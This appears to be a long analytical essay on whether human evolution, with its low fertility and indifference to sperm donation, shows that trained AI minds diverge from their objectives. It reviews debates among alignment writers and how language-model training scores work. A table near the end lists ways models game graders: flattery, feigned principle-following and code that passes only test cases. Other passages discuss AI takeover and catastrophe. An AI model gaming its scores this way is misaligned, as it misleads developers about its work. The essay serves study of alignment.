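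The number of children a person had explained 71 per cent of the variation in estimated fitness, and the number of grandchildren explained 94 per cent. The number of great-grandchildren explained only 53 per cent, because families that started having children earlier had more great-grandchildren by 2009. The ranking of social groups also depended on which generation was counted, since people from the top social group had more children than people from unskilled working families but fewer great-grandchildren by 2009.

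The study has limits. Healthier or happier couples may have both more children and more successful ones, which could hide some of the disadvantage of growing up in a large family. The registers cover only one part of a country with a generous welfare state. The estimate also counts only a person's own descendants, so it leaves out the help a childless aunt gives her nieces, which is part of inclusive fitness. But such help would reverse the result only if it led relatives of people with small families to have many more children, and there is no sign of that in countries where almost everyone's family is small.

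Young and colleagues followed families for longer, estimating how much people born in the Swiss parishes of Linthal and Elm between 1575 and 1735 had contributed to the parishes' gene pools in 1990, about ten generations later. The contribution was zero for 73 per cent of them, though this includes people whose descendants had all moved away. Number of children explained 28 per cent of the variation in contribution, compared with 57 per cent for number of grandchildren and 13 per cent for length of life. Children from larger families contributed slightly more each, the opposite of what we would expect if large families reduced their children's prospects.

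The main counterevidence comes from Quebec. Galor and Klemp (2019), in *Human genealogy reveals a selective advantage to moderate fecundity*, analysed a genealogy of nearly half a million people from 1608 to 1800. They inferred fecundity, the biological capacity to have children, from the time between a couple's wedding and their first child (Kimball, 2019, *Evolutionary changes played a crucial role in industrialization, study finds*). Couples who conceived soonest had the most children, but couples who took some months longer had more descendants after several generations. Galor and Klemp attribute this to the better literacy and marriage prospects of children in the somewhat smaller families.

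This finding is compatible with the Swedish one. Both groups of Quebec couples married to have children and had no modern contraception, so the comparison is between large families and slightly smaller ones, and it does not suggest that two children would have been best. The conditions also differed. *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, a 2008 study of Finland in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, reports a trade-off between the number of children and their reproductive prospects in a population with high mortality. In twentieth-century Sweden, nearly every child survived, and a child with poor school marks could still have a family.

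On the best current evidence, therefore, people in rich countries have far fewer children than would maximise their number of descendants. This counts against Dunbar's suggestion that people in different conditions all follow a rule of raising as many children to maturity as possible.

### The sperm-bank argument

The expense of raising children may explain why parents stop at two, but it doesn't apply to sperm donors, because other people raise their children. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observe that sperm and egg banks have to pay their donors, whereas people who cared about spreading their genes would pay the banks. They add that most tyrants did not try to use their power to have thousands of children. Dynomight mentions a Dutch man who may have fathered 1,000 children by donating sperm, and argues that no other way of spreading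 one's genes today comes close.

Sperm donation offers men less opportunity to have children than it seems to. One participant in the online debate put sperm banks' acceptance rates at 1 to 10 per cent and found that customers pass over many of the accepted donors. Donors must also abstain from ejaculation before each visit, which is inconvenient for men who have a partner or are looking for one.

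Suppose that a sperm bank accepts 5 per cent of applicants, customers choose half of those, and each chosen donor fathers 20 children. The average applicant then gains 0.05 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.5 children. For a man who would otherwise have two, that is a 25 per cent increase, and applying takes only some paperwork and a test. Most applicants would father no extra children, but a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would still apply.

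If every man applied to donate sperm, each would gain few children, because the number of women who want donated sperm is limited. If clinics in some country used donated sperm for 5,000 births a year and a million men applied, each applicant would gain 0.005 children on average. Men in general are therefore not missing out on huge families. But that much competition would also drive the payment to donors down to nothing, and then men would start paying to donate. Since sperm banks still pay donors, few of the men whose sperm they want can be very eager to have extra genetic children. Payments to egg donors are weaker evidence about women, because donating eggs requires hormone injections and a surgical procedure.

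Sperm donation supports premise 2 better than contraception does. A couple who stop at two children might be mistaken about what is best for their descendants, but a man who never considers donating sperm is not making that calculation at all. His behaviour is not evidence of what selection favoured in the past, since no ancestor had the chance to donate.

### Why families became small

*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) compares several explanations that evolutionary researchers have proposed for low fertility. These researchers disagree about what people are pursuing when they have small families and whether doing so helps their descendants.

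| Explanation | What people pursue | Why families shrank | Effect on long-run fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | Sex, status and other old rewards | New conditions provide the rewards without the children | Lowers it |
| Investment, as a mistake | Wealth and standing for themselves and their children | Modern jobs reward long and costly education | Lowers it |
| Investment, as a strategy | The same | A few well-equipped children eventually leave more descendants | Raises it |
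| Cultural transmission | Whatever successful or typical people around them do | People copy those who had few children | Usually lowers it |

Alignment writers usually assume the mismatch explanation. On this account, people evolved to strive for sex and status, and selection has not had enough time in two centuries to adjust those drives to abundance and contraception. Colleran notes that many evolutionary psychologists accept this account but almost nobody has developed it into a theory of why fertility falls. By itself, it does not explain why fertility fell when it did, or why it fell before modern contraceptives were common.

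The investment explanation is more specific. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* lists ways economic development makes growing up in a large family a disadvantage. Children no longer help to produce food, relatives live further away and so help less, and a good job requires years of schooling. Falling mortality also makes it safer to invest heavily in one child. In a study of British mothers, Lawson and Mace (2010) found that poorer and less educated mothers felt the greatest extra cost from a second child, while richer and better educated mothers felt the greatest extra cost from each later child.

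The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan combines the investment and mismatch explanations. He argues that humans evolved to seek wealth and status and to balance them against the number of children, because wealth and status used to predict whether children would survive and reproduce. In a modern economy, parents can spend almost without limit on a child's prospects, but the spending no longer produces more grandchildren. The Swedish results fit this argument well and are evidence against the view that investment is a successful long-run strategy, since smaller families brought better marks and higher incomes but no more descendants. Colleran likewise finds no evidence that low-fertility families make up for the lost descendants in later generations.

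Recent data are harder to explain by investment alone. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that fertility has fallen mainly outside the rich countries, and mainly among women with little money or schooling. In Sweden, children from richer families gained most from having few siblings, so we might have expected the rich to limit their family size most. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that the two economists also considered income, housing costs, childcare, women's education and urbanisation, but that none of these accounted for the pattern. They conjecture that modern life makes it expensive to have a third child and cheap to have none.

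Cultural transmission could explain how small families spread to people who gain little from them. Humans learn much of what they do by copying successful people and following the majority, and Colleran explains that these tendencies evolved because they usually helped people learn useful behaviour with little effort. But if the people who win prestigious jobs are those who postponed having children, others may copy that delay along with their other habits. Another hypothesis is that people whose friends and colleagues are mostly unrelated to them hear less encouragement to have children, because relatives have a genetic interest in one another's children and tend to encourage births.

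These explanations can all be partly right. Colleran suggests separating the origin of low fertility from its spread and persistence, since each may have different causes. For example, costly education might lead wealthy families to have fewer children, and everyone else might then imitate them.

These three explanations imply different things about what evolution put into human minds. If mismatch fully explains low birth rates, people have a set of fixed desires that once led to more children than they do now. If Kaplan is right, one of those desires is close to a desire for fitness, since parents still work hard for their children's success but measure it in diplomas and income. If cultural transmission is the main cause, selection gave people ways of learning what to want, which can lead to nine children in one society and one in another, but no target for family size. A low birth rate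 would then reduce fitness without departing from an evolved goal.

### Selection after the fall in fertility

Low fertility does not stop natural selection. As long as some people have more children than others for partly genetic reasons, the genes involved will become more common. Goodman and colleagues cite repeated findings that selection favours an earlier first birth in both traditional and modern populations. They also cite evidence that selection favours shorter height, lower cholesterol and lower blood pressure among modern American women.

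Geneticists have looked for such changes in DNA. In 2017 Augustine Kong and colleagues studied more than 100,000 Icelanders using a polygenic score for years of schooling, which adds up the small statistical effects of many genetic variants. People with higher scores had fewer children and had them later. Among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. In 2016 Jonathan Beauchamp found selection in the same direction among Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. He estimated that it reduced schooling by a month and a half per generation, far less than the actual rise in schooling over the same period, and he warned against projecting the effect beyond one generation.

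Both studies show selection on particular traits, currently including traits that lead to early births. A polygenic score for schooling reflects people's surroundings as well as their biology, so the variants in the score might not have this effect on fertility in a society where students could easily combine study with parenthood.

Some people in the debate about fitness expect selection to restore high birth rates eventually. People who want large families or dislike contraception will pass on any genes that contribute to those preferences. In 2019 the economists Jason Collins and Lionel Page included this effect in population forecasts and concluded that the world's population would grow larger than the UN expected.

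A simple calculation shows how much depends on heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that the separate effects of people's genes account for. In a standard model, average fertility rises in each generation by

heritability × variance in number of children / average number of children.

Suppose people have 1.5 children on average, with a variance of 1.69, and nothing else affects fertility. If heritability is 0.1, average fertility rises by 0.11 children in the first generation and takes between six and seven generations to reach 2.1. If heritability is 0.3, it reaches 2.1 in two generations.

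Fertility also changes for reasons other than selection. The world rate has fallen by about 0.03 births per woman a year since 1990. At that pace, the decline would cancel the first generation's gain of 0.11 in less than four years. Heritability can also change, because a gene that raises fertility under one set of customs may do nothing under another. Colleran lists models in which new ways of life appear faster than selection can respond to the old ones. In such a model, the children of a large religious family might inherit their parents' preference for early marriage but leave the community that made it normal. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found downward fertility trends in 219 of 236 countries and territories, and none of these trends were levelling off, so any recovery is too small or too recent to appear in national figures.

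These objections make a quick recovery unlikely, but they don't rule out a slow one if customs become stable. Even then, selection need not produce people who care about fitness itself, because a stronger wish for babies or a distaste for contraception would raise the birth rate just as well.

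## What the divergence argument supports under each reading of the objective

Most people with access to birth control have fewer children than they could raise. Whether, and how far, this diverges from evolution's objective depends on what the objective is and what we compare people with. Writers in the debate have proposed four objectives: each organism's inclusive fitness, the frequency of its alleles, the number of living humans, and the particular drives that selection favoured.

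| Objective | Is contraception a divergence? | How large is it? | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive fitness | Yes, if it leaves a person with fewer descendants and relatives don't make up the loss | About zero worldwide, 25% in a country with 1.5 births per woman | Ancestors who raised about two children |
| Inclusive fitness | Yes | About 20% | A man with two children who also applies to a sperm bank |
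| Inclusive fitness | Yes | About 99% | The most prolific sperm donors |
| Allele frequency | Yes for people with fewer children than average, no for the whole population | The gap between a person and the average | Other people alive at the time |
| Number of living humans | Yes, but a small one so far | Humans still outnumber a typical great ape species by over 10,000 to one | Other great apes |
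| Selected drives | No | None | What ancestors wanted |

### How much fitness people give up

One commenter on Sotala's essay argued that men who don't donate sperm could raise their fitness by more than 10,000 per cent by donating, at almost no cost. For a man with two children, that means at least 200 more, which some serial donors have achieved. But sperm banks reject most applicants, and on the assumptions used earlier, applicants average only half an extra child each. Another commenter described bypassing the banks by shipping sperm to a woman who has found a donor online. Each shipment costs about $125 and about 10 per cent of cycles lead to pregnancy, so each pregnancy costs roughly $1,250. A donor still has to find women who want his sperm, but the price is small compared with the cost of raising a child.

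Modern people's reproduction looks much better when the comparison is with their ancestors. Forager women raised only about two children each on average, and today's world average of 2.25 births per woman is no worse.

The sperm donor is the better baseline for judging whether people try to maximise their fitness, because he shows what they could achieve if they tried, but the ancestor is better for judging whether human minds promote fitness less well than they used to. Contraception is therefore strong evidence that people don't aim at fitness, but weak evidence that they have become much worse at achieving it.

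### Alleles that spread while the population shrinks

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an alignment researcher who defends the analogy, says that evolution promotes alleles that become more frequent relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total. Another commenter objected that an allele would then count as a perfect success if it rose to 100 per cent frequency while cutting the population from a million to ten.

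Benson-Tilsen accepts this consequence. In the comments on Jacob Cannell's 2023 essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he describes an allele that helps its carriers slightly but makes everyone reproduce less as it becomes common. Suppose non-carriers leave 1 − 0.2p successors each, where p is the share of carriers, and carriers leave 10 per cent more. Because carriers always leave more successors than non-carriers, the allele spreads to everyone. Each organism then leaves 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 successors, and the population shrinks by 12 per cent per generation until it dies out.

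This is an accurate description of selection within a population, but it does not fit the claim that *humans* have diverged. If every couple went from four children to two, no allele would become rarer. A person who has fewer children than average contributes a smaller share of the next generation's alleles, but not everyone can be below average. In a comment on Soares's essay, Martin Randall makes the related point that inclusive fitness does not apply to a whole species. On this reading, the argument has to be about individuals who pass up chances to spread their own alleles.

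### The case that humans are a success

Cannell draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. He takes evolution's objective to be something like the number of copies of the genes that define humans. By that measure, humans have done over 10,000 times better than a typical great ape species, which he counts as a mild success. He compares critics who point to condoms to an engineer who objects to one detail of a design that works. He notes that people have had something like condoms for at least 5,000 years and multiplied anyway.

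He also suggests that if intelligence tended to make species lose interest in reproducing, we might have found the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or elephants that then died out. But humans may be the only species that has ever been intelligent enough to build cities, so the lack of ruins is weak evidence about how often intelligence leads to extinction.

Cannell's result depends on what he counts and which species he compares. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* (2024) points out that the most numerous species is thought to be *Pelagibacter communis*, a bacterium with about 10²⁸ individuals. Trees come first by mass, and algae and grasses by the energy that flows through them. One commenter suggests that humans come first if we count all the energy they control, including power grids and fuel. Cannell can fairly reply that he only claims exceptional success for a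 recent species, but that comparison does not follow from natural selection.

He and Benson-Tilsen debated this in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). Benson-Tilsen distinguishes General Evolution from Lineage Evolution. In General Evolution, any pattern that is good at copying itself becomes common, whether it is a gene, a species or an idea. Lineage Evolution is the selection along the line of ancestors leading to one species. He argues that Lineage Evolution accounts for nearly all of the human brain's design, and that it selected for alleles that spread among those ancestors, not for species with large populations.

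Cannell replies that we should expect most individuals to fail. In many species only a tiny fraction reproduce at all, because evolution works by producing many variants, of which only a few persist. Benson-Tilsen answers that we have to ask whether an individual would have had more offspring if it had tried. A young salmon eaten by a bear would not have, but a healthy man who ignores sperm donation would. Cannell thinks the difference is irrelevant, since death and a decision not to reproduce are both evolutionary failures. Both do have the same effect on gene frequencies, but the contraception argument is about what minds aim at, and a decision is better evidence of that than an accident.

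Benson-Tilsen also argues that human numbers grew as a by-product of technology. People develop technology for their own reasons, it makes them powerful, and for a while a powerful species leaves more copies of its DNA. Recent history supports him. Since the 1960s, the world's population has more than doubled, largely because fewer people died young, even though people chose smaller families and births per woman fell by more than half. Population size is therefore poor evidence of what people are trying to do.

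### Whether past numbers can settle the question

Defenders of the analogy often reply that humans will eventually abandon their DNA or die out. Cannell rejects this as circular, because it uses a prediction of disaster to support an argument for disaster. He allows only evidence from the past, when the human population grew.

Benson-Tilsen responds in the dialogue that people's intentions are already evidence. He hopes to see the end of a world in which DNA copies keep increasing, and believes that others do too. A commenter on Cannell's essay argues similarly that if researchers could read an AI's plans and found that it intended to kill them, they would have evidence of danger before it acted. Cannell agrees that such plans would be evidence, so he can't dismiss human intentions merely because nobody has carried them out. But when a different commenter cited acquaintances who hope to leave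 biology behind, Cannell answered that such opinions are a poor guide to the future, just as opinions from around 1900 would have been to 2023.

The commenter with these acquaintances also compares two hypotheses. Human drives may support reproduction only in conditions like those in which they evolved, or they may keep supporting it however powerful people become. We would expect rapid population growth up to now under either hypothesis, so we can't use that growth to decide between them.

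A count of living humans also reacts slowly, and would still look like success for centuries after people had stopped replacing themselves. At 1.5 births per woman, with 2.1 needed for replacement, humans would take about 27 generations, or some 800 years, to lose a 10,000-fold lead.

Part of the disagreement is about what failure means. The commenter who set out the two hypotheses guesses that the future will achieve about 1 per cent of what evolution could have "wanted", and calls that a failure. Cannell counts only extinction or something close to it as failure. He would not call the world's richest people failures because they own far less than 1 per cent of the greatest possible fortune. He thinks his standard is the fair one because the warnings he is answering predict that AI will kill everyone.

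Cannell's argument also depends on there being many minds whose differences average out. In the dialogue he accepts that it fails if a single AI suddenly takes over the world, which he compares to a medieval person gaining magical powers. He puts the chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well in terms of fitness at 50 to 90 per cent, and concedes that this leaves a high risk of disaster. His reading of human history is reassuring about AI only if power stays spread among many systems.

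### When the objective is the drives themselves

If evolution selected people to want sex, children, status and so on, as Sotala holds, using contraception is not a divergence. People still want these things and weigh them against one another in new conditions.

But this reading can make almost any trained mind look faithful. A commenter on his essay describes an experiment in which researchers trained a simulated mouse to reach cheese that was always in the upper right of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the upper right. The commenter regards this as highly consistent, because the mouse did exactly what training had reinforced. But the training would still have failed if its purpose was to produce a mouse that finds cheese.

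The reader who defends the analogy against Sotala adds that constant drives can produce very different behaviour. Fear of death, curiosity and concern for others are ancient, but for most of history nobody could act on them by wiping out a disease. Then people used microscopes, factories and international organisations to eradicate smallpox. An outside observer might have thought humans had suddenly acquired a new drive.

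Sotala replies that people in the distant past would have understood the wish to end a disease, and might have celebrated the doctors as heroes. He thinks that if an AI extended its values to new situations in that way, we would generally be happy with the result. His reply is plausible for humans judging other humans, because they share the same basic drives. It is less reassuring about an AI whose drives merely led to similar behaviour during training.

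### The weak and strong forms

In the same exchange, Sotala distinguishes two versions of the argument. The weak version is that a behaviour, once created, continues whether or not it still has the effect that explains its existence, so an AI trained to pursue a goal in one context may fail to pursue it when the context changes enough. The strong version is that humans now act in ways completely divorced from what evolution selected them for, so we should expect an AI's behaviour to depart from its intended goal until it is practically unrecognisable.

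Sotala accepts the weak form and rejects the strong one. He thinks only the strong form requires evolution to have optimised consistently for "a single coherent thing". Unless we assume such an objective, modern behaviour could equally well mean that humans have departed from what evolution was optimising for or that evolution was never optimising for any one thing.

He is partly right. A person who has no children and doesn't help relatives with theirs has diverged a long way on any measure. But the strong form is about humans in general, and the average person has about two children. How far that is from the objective depends on the measure and even more on the baseline. The strong form also needs evidence that large divergence is usual, and humans are a single case.

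Sotala's critic replies that the weak form is "the only and sufficient argument" for inner misalignment and for a sharp left turn. On this view, it is enough that a mind has abstract drives, such as a desire for knowledge, which can lead to completely new behaviour when circumstances change. This holds whether or not the process that produced the mind had a single, unchanging goal.

Whether the weak form is enough depends on the conclusion it has to support. A commenter on *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* argues that humans show that a learning algorithm that rewards X need not produce a mind that wants X, even if the mind is clever enough to understand X and to know that the algorithm created it. The commenter says humans are the only known example of such a mind, and they don't have to be the "winners" of evolution to be one. They don't need an exact definition of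 inclusive fitness either, since people who know roughly how reproduction works still decline to maximise it.

The weak form of the argument is enough to refute the view that a mind will automatically adopt the objective it was trained on, but it doesn't establish how likely disaster is. A commenter on Cannell's essay illustrates this by leaving a blank for the probability that, without special precautions, a system trained on X will fail catastrophically to achieve X. The commenter thinks Soares would put it at around 90 per cent, and personally guesses about 50 per cent for the kinds of algorithm most likely to produce advanced AI. The commenter bases that guess on the algorithms themselves and thinks human evolution is too unlike them to help. A defender of the weak form who also expects catastrophe therefore needs a separate argument about AI.

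### Soares separates three claims

Soares had tried to untangle the argument a year earlier, after repeated objections to his statement that humans don't maximise fitness. He thought that people were running three claims together:

1. Humans do not literally optimise for inclusive genetic fitness, and regularly trade it off against other things.
2. If an AI's objectives included goodness in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good.
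3. AIs will not by default give humanity a significant share of the universe out of niceness.

He argues for the first two and leaves the third for another time. To support the first, he imagines an offer to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that more efficiently finds safe, well-supplied places to live. You would be just as attractive to potential partners. He expects most people to refuse, and not because they have worked out the effect on their number of descendants.

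In the comments on his essay, Shoshannah Tekofsky objects that some people do base their major decisions on how many children they will have and how well those children will do. Rob Bensinger asks whether such parents would raise many poor children with few prospects if that produced more descendants. Someone who maximised fitness would be strongly tempted to do so and would feel no revulsion. His question has some force because, in the Swedish records, small families improved children's school marks and incomes without producing more descendants. The parents Tekofsky describes may want many thriving children very much, but that is a different aim from fitness.

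The second claim is harder to support. Soares argues that the best outcomes by any standard are often extreme, and that concepts which agree in ordinary cases diverge in extreme ones, so a small mismatch between an AI's goals and ours would grow once the AI became powerful. Alex Turner responds that this seems to prove too much. He imagines a copy of himself who also values having $40 of coffee a month, and asks whether the two of them would be seriously at odds if one became very powerful. The copy's extra desire is easy to satisfy. The example suggests that the size of a difference matters less than whether the extra desire has a limit, since a desire for as much of something as possible could use up everything.

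In a comment on Sotala's essay, Cannell represents people's preferences and an AI's preferences as two directions. If the AI moves the world a distance d at an angle θ to the direction people prefer, they gain d cos θ. At 60 degrees they get half of what a perfectly aligned AI would have given them, and a more powerful AI at the same angle gives them more because it moves the world further. A critic answers that the angle won't stay the same, because greater power opens up options on which the two sets of preferences are almost unrelated, and at 90 degrees people gain nothing however powerful the AI is.

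Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the divergence to grow. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that whenever technology has offered people more of what they like, such as tasty food or sex without reproduction, people have accepted. They predict that an AI that cared a little about kindness would invent something that is to kindness what birth control is to fitness. But people have also accepted fertility treatment, which gives them the children they want. Technology can bring a desire closer to reproduction as well as separate the two, so the human record doesn't show that the divergence must grow.

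The second claim also reverses when the objective changes. Sperm donation would raise a man's inclusive fitness, but most men care little about it. People would have little to hope for from an AI that cared as little about their welfare. Cannell uses the same facts about people but takes the objective to be the number of humans, and concludes that an AI as well aligned with humanity as brains are with evolution would bring an unimaginable improvement.

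### Whether it matters that evolution can't want anything

Soares anticipates the objection that evolution had no definite objective to miss, because natural selection isn't really an optimiser and nobody can determine whether it "wanted" descendants or copies of the genome. He agrees, saying that evolution "is not really the sort of entity that can want", but this doesn't reassure him. He argues that people would have ignored evolution even if it had clearly demanded loyalty to the genes, and that its actual demands are too incoherent to make out. He expects an AI to regard humans in the same way. It could grant that people might object to its plans on some interpretations of their wishes, and then decide that those wishes were too muddled to count.

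Soares replies by predicting how an AI would treat people whose wishes are unclear, which is a different argument from the original. The original used human evolution as evidence that a mind can miss the objective that produced it, and the objection was that this evidence requires evolution to have an objective. Soares's prediction may be right, but it assumes that the AI will not care what people want, which the original argument was supposed to make likely. Unlike evolution, people can complain, explain themselves and change the training.

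Soares could have answered more directly that an objective can be vague in many cases and still clear in some. Human wishes conflict in many ways, but almost everyone would object to being killed, so those conflicts would not excuse an AI that killed everyone. Measures of fitness also conflict, but someone who neither reproduces nor helps relatives reproduce scores low on all of them.

Benson-Tilsen also keeps the evidence, but by distinguishing two kinds of misalignment. During the dialogue with Cannell, he stopped calling humans misaligned with evolution, because evolution does not plan and has no preferences about the distant future. Similarly, a program that searches for faster chip layouts reliably finds them but has no preferences about what the world should be like. He now reserves "values-misaligned" for cases where an agent makes another agent that then undermines its maker's goals.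 He calls a mind "selection-misaligned" if a powerful process selected it for X and it pursues something unlike X.

Humans can be selection-misaligned even though evolution has no goals. The comparison with AI also holds, because developers keep the systems that do well by some criterion, and those systems may end up pursuing something else. But we still have to say what humans were selected for. If it was each person's reproduction, people who could easily have more descendants and don't care to are selection-misaligned. If it was a set of drives that people still have, those people are not selection-misaligned. Benson-Tilsen says he doesn't need a precise comparison between two well-defined objectives, which is true for the weak form of the argument.

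Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, avoids the problem by imagining a designer who does have wishes. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes his suggestion of replacing evolution with "Ev", an intelligent designer who sets up the initial conditions for humanity and then leaves for 100,000 years. We can then ask whether humans turned out as Ev intended, but the answer depends on the intention we give Ev. If Ev wanted people to devote themselves to spreading their DNA, the fact that sperm banks pay their donors suggests that the plan failed. The population of more than 8 billion would be evidence of success if Ev wanted a large and thriving population.

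## Whether AI training has the single objective that evolution lacked

AI developers, unlike evolution, have intentions, and they write the code that scores their models. Sotala finds this encouraging. Humans evolved a mixture of motives partly because early brains were not clever enough to use fitness as their only goal. Developers could train an AI on one explicit goal from the start, so he expects AIs to stay much closer to that goal than humans stayed to fitness. His inference holds only if AI training has a single goal and the trained model comes to pursue that goal rather than something that merely accompanied it in training.

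### What language models are trained on

Training begins with text prediction. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually follows. If "mat" is the correct word after "The cat sat on the" and the model gives it a probability of 1/4, the loss is about 1.39. Raising the probability to 1/2 lowers the loss to about 0.69. Gradient descent, the training method, calculates how a small change in each of the model's parameters (its internal numbers) would affect the loss, then adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that the resulting "base model" has no personality of its own and imitates the author of whatever text it receives.

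Developers then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Often the scores come from human judgements. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate reward model to predict their choices. If the reward model gives answers A and B scores of s_A and s_B, its predicted probability that people will prefer A is

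1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

A lead of one point means that about 73 per cent of people should prefer A. The language model then trains on these scores.

An AI can also do the judging. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* describes the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in 2023, which drew on the UN Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and Anthropic's own research. Anthropic uses its principles to generate training data.

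A program can grade tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Training on such tasks has grown quickly. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that more than half of the training work at the data company Scale AI involved reinforcement learning by February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the leading companies' bet that training on millions of checkable tasks across thousands of simulated environments will produce general problem-solving ability.

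| Source of the score | What scores well | How a model can score well without doing what developers want |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | Giving a high probability to the actual next word | Accurately imitating an author who lies |
| Human judgement | Answers that people prefer | Flattering them |
| AI judgement | Answers that seem to follow written principles | Only appearing to follow them |
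| Checkable tasks | Answers that pass a test | Writing code that works only on the test cases |

### Several scores

Each of these scores, like the image classifier's loss function, meets some of the conditions for a single objective much better than fitness does. Each has a definite value, and no parameter has its own route into the next version of the model, unlike the t haplotype, which has its own route into the next generation of mice.

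But the scores can rank two answers differently. Suppose that answer A gets 0.9 from a program that tests code and 0.5 from a judge of honesty, while answer B gets 0.7 and 0.9. If developers give the program's score 80 per cent of the weight, A wins by 0.82 to 0.74. If they weight the two scores equally, B wins by 0.80 to 0.70. A weighted sum is a single number, so training has one objective as long as the weights stay the same. When developers change the weights or move on to other tasks, the objective changes.

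These changes are routine. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* says that developers interleave different kinds of training, usually to stop a model from losing earlier skills as it learns new ones. The essay describes three possible patterns, which it calls ecological generalists, conditional policies and strategy churn. Which one training favours depends on how easily the model can tell the environments apart and how strongly it is pushed to reuse the same internal mechanisms. In the earlier fur example, an animal that switches coats follows a conditional policy, while a population that evolves long fur and then short fur goes through something like strategy churn.

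Sotala's hope therefore fits AlphaGo, which had one criterion throughout, better than it fits a current language model. Even so, developers know which scores they used and when.

### Moving targets

The reader who compared evolution with AlphaGo's training replies to Sotala that RL can have shifting targets too, especially when several agents train against one another. If each new version of a program trains only against the previous one, it can keep winning while cycling through the same strategies, like the strains of *E. coli* that replace one another in a cycle.

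Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who rejects the analogy between evolution and AI training, points out that modern self-play systems test each new version against many opponents, most of them past versions of the same program. If new versions are only cycling through old strategies, these tests show a lack of progress. Natural selection lacks this remedy because it cannot bring back extinct competitors to test the current ones.

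Most checkable tasks have a more stable target, because whether a sum is right does not depend on what other models do. Competing answers do still affect the strength of training. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and each right answer is 0.75 above it. If six are right, each is only 0.25 above the average. A right answer always earns more than a wrong one, so the mix of answers changes how strongly training favors right answers but never makes it favor wrong ones. In the hawk-dove game, by contrast, a change in the mix of hawks and doves can reverse which type does better.

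For language models, training targets change mainly because developers replace tasks and repair graders. Developers therefore have more control over these changes than evolution had, but a model can still keep habits it learned on tasks they have since removed.

### Pope's two levels

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the comparison between evolution and AI training fails for a reason unrelated to how many objectives evolution had. Evolution shapes minds indirectly, by changing genomes, which set up a brain's learning process and the rewards it learns from, such as the pleasure of sweetness. The brain then learns its values over a lifetime. Gradient descent, by contrast, acts directly on the network that does the thinking.

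Natural selection works much more slowly than learning within a lifetime. Pope conservatively assumes that a brain makes two learning updates per second, which is about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation, or one round of natural selection. Nearly everything the brain has learned disappears when its owner dies, except what culture passes on. An AI company copying this would train a model for a billion steps, delete it, slightly alter the starting conditions and begin again. Pope argues that no sensible developer would do this, because it would waste almost all the computing power.

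In the contraception example, alignment writers usually treat the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment, meaning the use of a finished system in new conditions. Pope replies that every human brain starts learning afresh. People alive today learned what they want in a world with condoms and sweet shops, so they and their ancestors are separate "training runs" of the same learning system on different data. On his view, it is unsurprising that they behave differently from their ancestors, and this does not show that one trained mind will change its behaviour when its surroundings change.

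Pope also argues that ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive fitness, so their brains' rewards could not have taught them to value it. A reward can strengthen only thoughts that occur. A language model, by contrast, learns concepts such as honesty and human welfare from text prediction before RL begins, so rewards can strengthen behaviour that relies on them.

One objection is that Pope's argument only moves the train-and-deploy problem to the reward system. A modern person's brain develops in the modern environment, but evolution shaped its reward system, including the taste for sugar, in an earlier one. This is a good objection for food and sex, but it compares evolution to a developer designing a reward function, not to the training of a model on that function.

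The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worries that if a mind's values depend so heavily on its training data, each new AI, trained on new data with new methods, could turn out differently from the last. Pope replies that this dependence is to be expected, since developers choose the data and the methods. That choice does give developers influence, but they can use it well only if they can predict what a given training run will produce.

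Jan Kulveit (2023), in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, disputes Pope's claim that animals could not pass on what they learned until human culture made it possible. Animals pass on information in many ways besides genes, including imitation, chemical signals and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. In certain areas of a monkey's brain, about 10 per cent of neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another animal perform the same action, which suggests a substantial capacity for imitation. Kulveit thinks that culture may instead have started a new evolutionary search of its own. He argues that nobody understands this transition well, so Pope cannot be confident that nothing similar will happen with AI.

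Kulveit's objection is strong against Pope's claim about why human abilities took off so suddenly, but weaker against Pope's account of values. That account requires only that genes build a learning system and that the learning system produces the values. In that case, we would expect humans to be indifferent to fitness whether or not minds generally diverge from their training objectives, so human indifference is weak evidence about whether AI will diverge from its objectives.

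### What Yudkowsky and Soares say about the differences

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that gradient descent differs from natural selection in important ways, but they draw a pessimistic conclusion. Their online essay *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* focuses on how much information each process can store. The human genome has 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and selection can add only a few bits per generation. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter for each batch of text. Llama 3.1 405B, their example of a language model, has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly a thousand times the size of the genome.

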